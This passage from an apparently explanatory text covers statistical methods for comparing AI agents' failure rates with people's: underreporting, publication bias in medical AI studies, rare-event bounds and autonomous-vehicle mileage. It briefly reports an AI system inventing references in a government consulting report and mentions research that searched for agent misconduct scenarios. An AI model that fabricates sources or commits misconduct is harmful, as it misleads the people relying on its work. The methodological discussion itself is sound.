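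Mandatory reporting removes the choice of whether to report, but people still have to notice the failure. Lin and colleagues describe the limits of a US order that requires companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Companies differ in how much they can find out about a crash, several reports may describe the same one, and the order doesn't provide the exposure data needed to calculate a crash rate. A reporting duty that covers agents but not people could even make the comparison worse, by making only agents' failures more likely to be reported.

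Evaluators can also audit a random sample of tasks, examining the results closely and checking which of the failures they find were already in the record. If they find 10 human failures and the record contains 2 of them, the human reporting probability is about 20%. This method assumes that auditors recognise failures when they see them, and it works better for common failures than severe ones. In the running example, an audit of 2,000 tasks on each side would find about 4 agent failures and 10 human ones, but probably no severe failures.

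*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* audited its own search by checking a random 280 of the 2,775 database entries that the search had passed over. It found 23 that belonged in its collection. If the same share holds for the rest, the search missed about 230 incidents in total, with a 95% interval of roughly 150 to 330. This estimate corrects for incidents the search missed, but not for failures that never reached either database.

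Asking a random sample of people about their mistakes is cheaper than examining their work. Random sampling also prevents enthusiastic reporters from dominating the results, but respondents may still misremember. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (National Academies Press, 2009) reviewed a NASA survey of pilots and explains that valid statistical conclusions about a population require this kind of sampling. It also found that respondents often rounded their answers to numbers ending in 0 or 5, one of several problems that raised serious concerns about the data.

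Capture-recapture estimation, which biologists use to count wild animals, infers the number of unrecorded failures from the overlap between two records:

estimated total = entries in record A × entries in record B ÷ entries in both

Of the two databases behind the 695 incidents, one had 20 incidents with "agent" in the title and the other had 16, with 6 in both. The first database contained 6 of the second's 16 incidents, or 37.5%. If it also contained 37.5% of all such incidents, there would be about 53 in total (20 × 16 ÷ 6). The databases contain 30 different incidents, so about 23 would be missing from both. This estimate is fragile because it is based on only six matches. Four matches would have given a total of 80, and eight would have given 40.

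The method assumes that being in one record doesn't make a failure more likely to be in the other, and that every failure has some chance of being recorded. Incident databases probably violate both assumptions, because they rely on the same news. Suppose there are 200 failures, and 100 are newsworthy while the rest stay secret. If each database independently picks up half of the newsworthy ones, each will have 50 entries, with about 25 in both. The estimate will be about 100, which misses every secret failure. Kumar and colleagues similarly note that duplicate reports in their registry can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed.

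When none of these methods gives a reliable figure, evaluators can still put bounds on the reporting ratio, which is the probability that an agent's failure is recorded divided by the probability that a person's is. The true rate ratio is the observed ratio divided by the reporting ratio. If an audit shows that at least 20% of human failures are recorded, the reporting ratio can't exceed 5, because at most 100% of agent failures can be recorded. If the evaluators also believe that agents' failures are at least as likely to be recorded as people's, the reporting ratio lies between 1 and 5. An observed rate ratio of 3 then means a true ratio between 0.6 and 3, so the agent could be better or worse than people. An observed ratio of 8 means a true ratio between 1.6 and 8, so the agent is worse throughout the range. Because the conclusion depends on the bounds, evaluators should state how large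 the reporting ratio would have to be to reverse it.

### When a person approved what the agent did

Many failures involve both a person and an agent, and how coders classify them can determine which appears to fail more often. Suppose a company gives 10,000 tasks to an agent and 10,000 similar tasks to people. The agent's tasks lead to 12 failures, and in 7 of them an engineer had approved the harmful step. The people's tasks lead to 8 failures. The agent has more failures than people if coders attribute all 12 to it, but fewer if they attribute those 7 to the engineers who gave approval.

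| How coders count the 7 approved failures | Agent | People | Agent ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the agent's | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |
| Not at all | 5 | 8 | 0.6 |
| As people's | 5 | 15 | 0.3 |

The last two rows contain a mistake, because they remove failures from the agent's count without removing the tasks on which those failures occurred. If 4,000 of the agent's tasks required an engineer's approval, its 7 failures on those tasks give a rate of 17.5 per 10,000. Its 5 failures on the 6,000 tasks without approval give a rate of 8.3 per 10,000, almost the same as the people's rate of 8. Approval may not have caused the higher rate, since companies tend to require it for the riskiest work. Coders should therefore treat an agent with a human approver as a separate group and record its failures and exposure separately. An employer deciding whether to use the agent at all should count all 12 failures,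 because failures on approved tasks also result from using it.

Existing catalogues handle mixed cases differently. When a report names several causes, ROGUE-AI records the one closest to the agent's decision, which tends to emphasise the agent's role. Its two AI labellers also agreed least on whether an agent's decision caused the harm. Their agreement on that question was 0.65, compared with 0.88 on whether there was an attacker, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

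The Agent Incident Registry has separate categories for incidents in which an agent acted and those in which a person acted on an AI system's output. Kumar and colleagues marked 113 of the 487 records as debatable. Of the records in which an agent acted, 33% involved real harm, but that share could range from 27% to 42% depending on how coders resolved the debatable cases.

The same failure can also belong in both an AI record and a human one. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* includes a report for which the Australian government paid the consulting firm Deloitte A$440,000. An AI system had invented some of the report's references, which an academic outside the firm discovered after publication. This case can reasonably appear both in a catalogue of AI failures and in a record of consultants who failed to check their work. An analyst who compares the two records without removing the overlap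 will count one failure against both AI and people.

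## How published studies are selected

Incident records leave out failures that nobody reported, while published research leaves out comparisons that nobody ran and results that researchers never wrote up. Publication bias is the distortion that arises when some results are more likely to be published than others. Better incident reporting would not remove it, because even if a hospital logged every error by its doctors and its AI system, researchers could still publish only the comparisons in which the AI did better.

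### What researchers choose to test and report

Selection begins when researchers decide which comparisons to run, before there are any results. Exam questions cost little to use, have known answers and put no patient at risk. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 used exam-style tasks, 1,857 used simulated situations and only 1,048 used data from real patients. Wrong answers in exams and simulations don't harm patients, so most of this research provides little evidence about severe failures in ordinary care.

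Researchers also choose what to measure, and that choice can hide harm. *Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Matsuoka, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 247 studies, of which 143 measured accuracy, 23 measured how well models controlled harmful information, and none measured security. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI assistance improved the quality of clinical documentation, but that factual error rates remained at roughly 26% to 36%. Reporting only the quality scores would have made the assistance look much better than it was.

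A study that measures many outcomes is more likely to find a difference by chance. If an agent and people are equally good on ten unrelated outcomes, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A paper that focuses on that outcome can mislead readers even if all its numbers are correct.

Choosing among models has a similar effect. When Matsuoka and colleagues took the best model in each study instead of the average, the mean accuracy score rose from 0.73 to 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models*, Shan, Chen and colleagues (2025) recorded only the best model from each of 30 studies. Comparing the best of several models with the average clinician favours the AI. A hospital would sensibly use the best model, but it takes another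 test on new cases to find out how much of that model's lead was luck.

Authors then decide how to describe the results. Methodologists call a description "spin" if it makes findings look better than the data support, whether or not the authors intend it. *Moderate to high levels of spin in studies*, a review of research on shoulder surgery, includes as spin the claim that a treatment is safe because harms did not differ significantly, when the study was too small to detect a difference. This form matters a great deal for severe failures, because a test with 50 people and 50 agent runs may well produce none on either side, which is very weak evidence that the agent is as safe as people.

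Spin is common outside AI research too. *Characterizing Spin in Psychiatric Clinical Research Literature Using Large Language Models* reports that a language model judged 296 of 663 abstracts to have possible or probable spin.

### How equal safety can look like a large difference

Suppose agents and people are equally safe, and both fail in 20% of staged dangerous situations. A thousand research teams each compare 1,000 agent runs with 50 human runs, one per person. About 5% of the teams will find a statistically significant difference by chance. If journals accept only those results, about 50 of the 1,000 studies will be published.

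The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two failure rates varies by chance, is:

√(0.2 × 0.8 × (1/1,000 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.058, or 5.8 percentage points

A difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors, or about 11.4 percentage points, to be significant, so every published difference is at least that large. The average published difference is about 13.6 points, although the true difference is zero. In a typical published study that favours the agent, people appear to fail about 34% of the time and the agent 20%.

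The distortion grows as the human group shrinks. The table keeps 1,000 agent runs in each study and changes only the number of people.

| People in each study | Smallest publishable difference | Average published difference |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 3.7 points | 4.4 points |
| 200 | 6.1 points | 7.2 points |
| 50 | 11.4 points | 13.6 points |

Adding agent runs barely reduces the average published difference, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the sample of people. With 50 people and a million agent runs, the average would still be about 13.2 points. A paper that reports an enormous number of runs may therefore still be a small study if it tested few people.

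Selection also exaggerates real differences. If the agent fails 15% of the time and people fail 20% of the time, about one in seven studies with 50 people will find a significant difference. Nearly all of those will correctly show the agent failing less often, but by at least 11 percentage points, more than twice the true gap of 5.

When agents and people are equally safe, published errors in both directions roughly cancel out, so the average of all 50 studies would show a difference close to zero. If the studies that favour people also stay unpublished, the remaining 25 or so will all report that agents are much safer.

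### Who gains from which result

Developers gain from results that favour their agents, and they can decline to publish tests that go badly. Safety researchers gain attention and funding from alarming results, as do companies that sell protection against AI mistakes. These include the company behind the Agent Incident Registry and CodeRabbit, which sells code review and has published a report on faults in AI-written code. Academics with no product to sell still benefit from surprising findings in either direction.

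These pressures don't cancel out, partly because the groups tend to study different situations. A developer may test thousands of routine tasks, while a safety researcher looks for the few situations in which the agent behaves badly. Averaging their results would give a failure rate for a mix of tasks that doesn't occur in real use.

Researchers often build demonstrations by searching for a failure, as Lynch and colleagues did when they adjusted their misconduct scenarios. Suppose a team tries 100 scenarios, and the agent fails 60% of the time in five of them and never in the rest. A paper about those five would report a 60% failure rate, while the rate across all 100 is 3%. The 60% figure is accurate for those five scenarios, and developers should want to know about them. But neither figure is the failure rate in ordinary work, which depends on how often each situation arises.

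An author's stake in a result is a good reason to ask what else they tried, but it doesn't show that the result is false. Overstatement is also common in research that no company pays for, as the medical literature shows.

### AI against clinicians, up to 2019

In *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies from 2010 to June 2019 that compared deep learning systems with experts at reading medical images. They found 81 non-randomised studies and only 10 registered randomised trials, two of which had published results. Nine of the 81 studies were prospective, meaning researchers planned them before collecting the cases, and six of those nine took place in real clinics.

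The median study compared the AI with five clinicians, four of them experts. The reviewers rated 58 of the 81 studies at high risk of bias, often because they had too few participants or weak statistical analysis. Yet 61 abstracts described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians, and only two described it as not superior. None of the 23 abstracts that claimed superiority mentioned that the result needed prospective trials.

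Company funding does not account for most of the 61 favourable abstracts. Companies funded nine of the studies outright and one jointly, and another 12 studies did not report their funding. Even if all 22 had favourable abstracts, the other 39 came from studies with academic funding or none.

One of the two published trials assigned 350 children at Chinese eye clinics to assessment with or without an AI system that diagnosed cataracts. The system's diagnoses were 87% accurate, compared with 99% for senior consultants, although it had scored 98% in an earlier, less strict test that was not randomised. However, it was three times as fast as the consultants, and patients were slightly more satisfied with it. A paper that emphasised speed and satisfaction could have presented the same trial as a success for AI.

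### Has practice changed?

Randomised trials have become more common. In *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI*, Ko, Hwang and colleagues (2026) found 73 trials published by early April 2026, whereas a late-2024 review they cite found five trials of language models. Most medical AI research still takes other forms. Of the 4,609 studies Chen and colleagues identified, only 19 were prospective randomised trials with real patient data. The trials in Ko's review also test what happens when people receive an AI tool, rather than whether the AI fails more than a clinician.

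Journals now regularly publish results that are unfavourable to language models. The models outperformed people in 33% of the 1,046 direct comparisons that Chen and colleagues counted. Clinicians were more accurate than the best model in 20 of the 30 studies that Shan and colleagues reviewed. Most of those studies tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they are better evidence about what journals publish than about current models. They also do not prove that selection has stopped, because nobody knows how many comparisons remain unpublished.

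Methods have improved less. Shan and colleagues rated 67% of the studies they reviewed at high risk of bias, compared with 72% in the 2020 review, which used the same assessment tool. In the cancer studies that Santos and Amorim-Lopes reviewed, the number of clinicians compared with each model ranged from 1 to 109. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases* reports that 24 of 31 studies lacked blinding, and that in most of the 31, researchers asked each question only once. Researchers who ask once can't show how much the answers vary, and readers can't tell whether they kept the best of several answers.

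Harm is still the most poorly reported part of the published record. Only 27 of the 74 trial reports in Ko and colleagues' review fully covered the AI's errors, including how the researchers found them and what they implied, though this is a demanding standard and some of the others covered errors partially. Naye, Ouellet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, found 11 studies that compared care with and without AI support. Only two had specified safety outcomes in advance, and none reported how often clinicians overruled the AI. Even in the better-designed studies, an evaluator would find almost no usable data on the rate of severe failures.

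### Registering the plan

Registration means publishing a study's plan before collecting data. For a comparison of agents with people, the plan should name the version of the agent, the human group, the number of runs and participants, the main analysis and the threshold for a severe failure. Readers can then see whether the researchers changed the outcome measure after seeing the results. They can also look for registered studies that never appeared, which is how Nagendran and colleagues knew about eight trials without results.

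Some fields have barely adopted preregistration. *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*, a review of AI that reads dental X-rays, found that none of the studies it covered provided a registration or an accessible protocol. Reviews can also be registered late. Matsuoka and colleagues searched the literature in January 2025 and registered their review in June 2026, though they clearly labelled the registration as retrospective.

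Registering studies in advance works less well for agents than for drugs, because a developer can run an agent through the whole test in an afternoon and register the study only if the agent does well. An outside body can prevent this by writing the scenarios and keeping them secret until both the agent and the people have taken the test.

Researchers who search for failures should publish every scenario they tried, with the number of runs and failures in each. In the earlier example, readers would then see the 95 scenarios without failures. But nobody can easily verify that such a list is complete, and developers can train later models on published scenarios. To limit such training, researchers can publish results for every scenario but withhold the full text of some.

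### Funnel plots and rare failures

A funnel plot is a graph that reviewers use to look for missing studies. Each study is a point, placed horizontally by the difference it found and vertically by its precision. Large studies cluster near the top, and small ones scatter more widely below, so the points should form a symmetrical funnel. If small studies with unfavourable results are missing, one lower corner of the funnel will be empty.

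A funnel plot needs a reasonable number of studies. Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, planned one if they could pool at least ten studies, but they could pool only four. Naye and colleagues also dropped a planned check for missing evidence because they could not do a meaningful one with the studies they had.

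A funnel plot can fail to show selection even when it includes many studies. In the worked example, journals publish significant results in both directions. The missing studies leave a hole in the middle of the funnel, but its two sides stay roughly symmetrical, so a reviewer who checks only for symmetry would find nothing wrong.

Rare failures cause the opposite problem, making the funnel plot suggest bias where there is none. Reviewers usually plot a ratio of failure rates, which they can't calculate when neither side fails. A common fix is to add half a failure to each side. Suppose a study has 1,000 agent runs and 500 people, with no failures. The adjusted ratio is (0.5 ÷ 1,000) ÷ (0.5 ÷ 500) = 0.5, so the agent appears to fail half as often as people. With 50 people instead of 500, the ratio is 0.05, and the agent appears to fail one-twentieth as often. The smaller studies all appear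 to favour the agent, so the plot looks lopsided, even though researchers published every study and none had any failures. Reviewers can avoid this artefact by leaving out studies without failures, but that discards evidence that failures are rare.

### Shared data and independent replication

Other researchers can use shared data to check the grading or apply a different severity threshold. In the 2020 review, four of the 81 studies had public data and six had public code. Medical records and company logs are often too sensitive to publish, though an outside auditor may be able to inspect them under a confidentiality agreement. Sharing data from published studies also doesn't show what unpublished studies found.

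Replication is a stronger check, because a chance result is unlikely to recur in a new sample. Nagendran and colleagues suggest that companies work with non-profit organisations on independent prospective tests. In driving, an institute funded by insurers has analysed Waymo's crashes. Anyone repeating a study needs to know exactly which system it tested, but only 17 of the 74 trial reports in Ko and colleagues' review fully described the version of the AI. The developer may also have withdrawn that version by the time anyone tries to repeat the study.

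A replicator without a commercial stake can still prefer a striking result. Funders can guard against this by agreeing to publish the replication before anyone knows the result. They should also pay for a larger human group than the original study had, since repeating a comparison with another 50 people would leave most of the uncertainty.

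## How much evidence rare failures require

A study with complete records and no selective publication can still be too small to compare severe failures. The agent in the running example fails severely once in 10,000 tasks on average, but evaluators who watch 10,000 tasks may see none or three. To compare such counts, they need to know how much the counts vary by chance.

### How rare failures vary

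The Poisson model gives the probability of each count when failures occur independently and at a constant rate:

probability of k failures = μᵏ × e^(−μ) ÷ k!

Here μ is the expected number of failures (the failure rate times the exposure), e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k, with 0! equal to 1. Over 10,000 tasks, μ is 1 for the agent and 0.5 for people. The agent then has a 37% chance of no severe failures, 37% of one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more. If each side did 10,000 tasks, the agent would have more severe failures than people only 47% of the time, although its true rate is twice theirs. The counts would tie 35% of the time, and people would have more 18% of the time.

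A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of rates. Kalra and Paddock explain in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that if researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. One severe failure in 10,000 tasks gives a 95% interval from 0.025 to 5.6 per 10,000, so the upper limit is about 220 times the lower limit. Ten failures in 100,000 tasks give the same estimated rate but a narrower interval, from 0.5 to 1.8 per 10,000.

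### When nothing has gone wrong

If an agent's failure rate is p, the chance that it completes n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied it to published series of keyhole operations. No patient in any series lost a limb or died from a blood-vessel injury, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the size of the series.

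Suppose people doing some job cause one severe failure per 50,000 tasks. An agent needs about 150,000 failure-free tasks to show that it is no worse, because 3 ÷ 150,000 is 1 in 50,000. If it fails once, it needs about 237,000 tasks. *MIL-STD-690D*, a US military standard for component failure rates, contains the same calculation for a rate of 1 per 100,000 hours, which gives 299,375 hours with no failures, 474,375 with one and 629,375 with two. These figures are twice as large because the failure rate is half as high.

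| Severe failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance of passing if as safe as people | If the agent's rate is half the human rate | If it is a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150,000 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 237,000 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 315,000 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

An agent that fails half as often as people will therefore probably not pass any of these tests. Before they start, evaluators also have to decide how many failures to allow. If they plan to allow none, see one and then extend the test to 237,000 tasks, an agent that is only as safe as people will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

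An upper bound on a failure rate is a poor substitute for an estimate of the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use the rule of three for side effects that no trial patient had, and warns that this can make a side effect look more common than it is. The error grows when analysts add bounds. If an agent completes 10,000 tasks without any of 100 kinds of severe failure, the bound for each kind is 3 per 10,000. Adding them gives 300 per 10,000, but the correct bound for all kinds together is still 3 per 10,000, because the agent had no severe failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) makes the general point that cautious bounds can backfire in later calculations, and recommends combining the data with whatever else is known about the risk.

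A zero-failure test is also unsuitable for harms that happen without the agent. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller, calculated that finding no liver problems in 1,250 patients would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the study added a comparison group because some patients were expected to have liver problems even without the drug.

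### Comparing two uncertain rates

The 150,000-task figure applies only if evaluators know the human rate exactly, but in most comparisons both rates are uncertain. Measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 failures, by Kalra and Paddock's formula. If people fail once per 50,000 tasks, somebody would have to watch them do about 4.8 million tasks to see that many failures.

A standard method treats the total number of failures as fixed and tests how they divide between the agent and people. If both have the same failure rate, the probability that any given failure is the agent's equals the agent's share of the total exposure, measured here in tasks. Suppose the agent and people each do 100,000 tasks, and the agent has 1 severe failure while people have 7. With equal rates, the eight failures would divide like eight coin tosses. The chance of a split at least as lopsided as 7 to 1, in either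 direction, is 18 in 256, or 7%. The agent's observed rate is one-seventh of the human rate, yet the difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the agent's rate to the human rate runs from 0.003 to 1.11.

If agents and people have equal exposure and the same true failure rate, five failures will split 5 to 0 in one direction or the other about 6% of the time, so five failures in total can never produce a significant difference at the 5% level. An 8 to 0 split would occur less than 1% of the time. *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* points out that a count of zero on one side can be clear evidence of a difference if the other side has enough events.

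Whether a result near the 5% threshold counts as significant can depend on the statistical method. *exactci*, a guide to statistical software (Fay, 2026), compares 2 events among 17,877 people with 10 among 20,000. The standard test gives a significant p-value of 0.042, but the 95% interval from the same command includes a ratio of 1, so by that measure the difference is not significant. The two disagree because the p-value adds up the probabilities of every split at least as unlikely as the observed one, while the interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Evaluators should choose one method in advance.

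Suppose the agent in the running example fails severely twice as often as people. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, evaluators would need to observe about 68 severe failures in total, which would take roughly 450,000 tasks done by the agent and another 450,000 done by people. Many copies of the agent might finish their share in days, but people would take much longer.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equally safe

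If the agent and people each have one severe failure in 10,000 tasks, the observed rate ratio is 1, with a 95% interval from about 1/78 to 78. It would be correct to report "no significant difference", but the data are equally compatible with the agent being dozens of times as dangerous as people or dozens of times as safe. Smaller studies are more likely to find no significant difference.

Showing that an agent is about as safe as people requires a non-inferiority test. Evaluators first fix a margin, the largest increase in the failure rate they would accept. They conclude that the agent is not unacceptably worse than people only if the upper bound for the rate ratio is below the margin. The 150,000-task test has no margin, so an agent exactly as safe as people fails it 95% of the time.

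The number of tasks needed depends largely on the margin. If the agent and people both cause 1 severe failure per 50,000 tasks, a test with a margin of 2 requires about 26 severe failures on each side, or 1.3 million tasks each, for an 80% chance of passing. With a margin of 1.25, it requires about 250 failures and 12.4 million tasks on each side. The looser margin requires fewer tasks because it tolerates more harm. Over a million tasks, people would cause 20 severe failures, and an agent just inside the margin of 2 would cause almost 40. The people exposed to those extra failures have an interest in where the margin is set, so a developer shouldn't set it alone.

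### How many miles would be enough?

In a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to prove their safety. They used the 2013 US rates for human drivers of 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

| What the driving would show, with 95% confidence | Miles for deaths | Miles for injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million | 3.9 million |
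| The car's own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| A rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first mileage for deaths and about 500 years to cover the last. The last row assumes 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it exists. With 5 billion miles, the chance would be 50%. If the improvement were 5% instead of 20%, the cars would need 215 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before the cars go on sale. They called even these figures optimistic because the calculations treated the human rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

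Researchers at Waymo later repeated the exercise with data from 2022 and corrected the unit from deaths, which Kalra and Paddock had used, to vehicles in fatal crashes. A car's record shows how often that car is in a fatal crash, and many fatal crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2021 there were 1.96 vehicles in fatal crashes and 1.37 deaths per 100 million miles, so comparing by deaths makes human drivers look safer than they are.

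The Waymo researchers also calculated how many miles it would take to detect much larger improvements. Their human benchmark was 0.11 vehicles in serious-injury crashes per million miles. If a car's rate were 90% lower, it would need to drive 56.3 million miles to detect the difference with 80% power. Human drivers would have about six such crashes over that distance, and the car fewer than one. A rate 50% lower would take 240 million miles to detect, and one 25% lower would take more than a billion. For fatal crashes, detecting a 90% reduction would take 340 million miles.

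The arithmetic in the two analyses agrees closely. They differ mainly in how much better the cars are expected to be, which nobody knows in advance. *Comparison of Waymo Rider Only Crash Rates by Crash Type* reports that Waymo's driverless cars had covered 56.7 million miles by January 2025. But in December 2025, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues wrote in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that very few companies had enough mileage for statistical tests, and only one had published enough data for a rigorous analysis.

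### Copies of one model fail together

The Poisson model assumes that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) notes these assumptions when applying the model to road tests. Copies of one AI model violate the independence assumption because they share the same weaknesses.

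When tasks come in groups whose outcomes resemble each other, the data contain less information than the number of tasks suggests:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of tasks, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes in the same group. If ρ is 0, the tasks are independent, and if it is 1, all the tasks in a group succeed or fail together. For 100,000 tasks, with 100 for each of 1,000 customers and a correlation of 0.05, the effective sample size is 100,000 ÷ 5.95, or about 16,800. If there are no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 33,000 to about 1 in 5,600.

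A correlation of 0.05 is strong when failures are rare. If one task in a group of 100 fails, each of the other 99 has about a 5% chance of failing too, so on average about five others fail with it.

Adding tasks for the same customers hardly helps. If each of the 1,000 customers supplied 1,000 tasks, the effective sample would be only about 19,600. If 10,000 customers each supplied 100, the total would still be a million tasks, but the effective sample would be 168,000. Evaluators should therefore spread a test over as many customers, systems and kinds of request as they can.

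Human failures are also correlated, since one person's tasks form a group and colleagues share training and tools, but weaknesses vary more across a workforce than across copies of an agent. The formula also doesn't account for flaws that all the groups share but the test never triggers. If every copy would mishandle the next leap day, a test that ends in January won't reveal it, however many customers take part.

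Evaluators usually see too few severe failures to estimate the correlation ρ from them. They can estimate ρ from minor failures instead, assuming that minor and severe failures cluster in the same way, or they can report the upper bound for several values of ρ.

### A new version weakens the old record

The second assumption, that the failure rate is constant, doesn't hold when the developer changes the model. An update may remove the cause of an old failure, introduce a new one, or both. If the old version completed 150,000 tasks and the new one has completed 10,000, all without a severe failure, pooling them gives an upper bound on the severe failure rate of 1 in 53,000, while using only the new version's tasks gives 1 in 3,300.

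The truth is usually in between, because the versions have much in common. One option is to count each old task as a fraction of a new one. If each counts as a fifth, the old record contributes 30,000 tasks and the bound becomes about 1 in 13,000. Choosing the fraction takes judgement, but evaluators can inform it by putting both versions through the same staged dangerous situations and giving the old record less weight the more the versions' failures differ. Evaluators should treat a change in the agent's instructions, tools or permissions the same way.

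*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, describes a related approach to Kalra and Paddock's problem. Its author and colleagues asked how much accident-free driving adds to engineers' existing confidence in a car, and later extended the method to changes in the car or its use. Strong claims remained hard to prove, and the result depended heavily on the initial confidence. This dependence makes the method more realistic but also easier to abuse, because a developer who starts out confident needs little evidence to remain confident.

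### When a few failures cause most of the harm

The calculations so far count severe failures but don't account for the size of the losses. Suppose an agent causes 99 severe failures that cost $200,000 each and one that costs $50 million. The average loss is $698,000, and the $50 million failure accounts for 72% of the total. An evaluator whose study ended just before that failure would have reported an average of $200,000.

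Losses like these are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are common enough for a few of them to dominate the total. Statisticians often model the tail by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the losses above a high threshold:

chance that a loss exceeds the threshold by more than y = (1 + ξy ÷ σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ determines how slowly the chance of larger losses declines. The average excess is σ ÷ (1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1 and is infinite otherwise. In the table, the threshold and σ are both $100,000.

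| Shape ξ | Average severe loss | Chance that a severe loss exceeds $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $225,000 | 1 in 3.9 million |
| 0.5 | $300,000 | 1 in 2,550 |
| 0.8 | $600,000 | 1 in 240 |

With 50 severe failures and a true shape of 0.5, the 95% interval for the shape would run from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Evaluators would need 2.5 million tasks to observe that many failures at a rate of 1 per 50,000, and they still couldn't tell which row of the table applies. The choice of threshold adds more uncertainty. A low threshold includes ordinary failures that follow a different pattern, while a high one leaves few losses to fit, so analysts normally try several and check whether the estimated shape stays about the same.

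No real loss is infinite, because a company can lose only a limited amount, so an estimated shape near 1 is best read as a sign that the data don't determine the average. Reporting the average with and without the largest loss is then more honest than giving one figure. Agents' losses may also have heavier tails than people's, since one mistake can spread through many copies, as Lovable's faulty login check did.

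### Near misses and minor failures as stand-ins

Evaluators can get results much sooner by counting events that are more common than severe failures. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, which would reduce the driving needed to about a million miles. He argued that seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from becoming fatal when the car drives itself. Thomas (2016) added in the same discussion that the cars would have to drive in the same range of conditions as people, and equally often in each. Waymo also used low-severity events to track improvements, and judged in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that 6.1 million miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in them.

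The approach depends on a stable ratio between minor and severe events. Herbert Heinrich, who worked on industrial safety for an American insurer, proposed in 1931 that for every major injury at work there are about 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Critics object that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones, so a factory can prevent many cut fingers without making an explosion less likely.

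Human crash data give each side some support. In the 2022 records that Waymo's researchers compiled, there were 10 to 13 vehicles in injury crashes for every vehicle in a crash with a serious or fatal injury. The ratio was similar nationally and in the counties containing Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. But for every vehicle in a fatal crash, the number in injury crashes ranged from 51 around Phoenix to 101 in San Francisco. San Francisco had only 34 vehicles in fatal crashes, so chance explains some of the difference. The ratio seems more consistent between neighbouring levels of severity than between distant ones.

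Even if the ratio of minor to severe failures is stable among people, it may not hold for agents. In the running example, the agent has fewer minor failures than people but twice as many severe ones, so judging it by minor failures would make it look safer than it is. Less severe outcomes can also understate a system's advantage over people. Waymo reports 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than its human benchmark but only 82% fewer injury crashes of all kinds, though the first figure comes from few crashes. Near misses have the further problem that many go unrecorded.

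A stand-in for harm is most credible when the remaining steps to harm are the same for people and agents. For example, if people and agents send deletion requests through the same permission check, and it blocks the same share of each group's dangerous requests, evaluators can compare blocked requests. They should test whether the shares match by sending a sample of both groups' requests through the check in a copy of the system.

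Simulation is another way to observe more severe failures. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) made dangerous events more frequent in simulated traffic and corrected for the increase. If a simulation makes a certain hazard 100 times as common as on real roads, each resulting crash counts as a hundredth of a crash. They estimated that Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, would crash about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. A difference that large is easy to establish, but for a system close to human performance, errors in the simulated traffic could easily be larger than the difference evaluators want to measure. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed the known ways to shorten road tests and found that none could fully replace the tests.

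## Comparisons with human drivers

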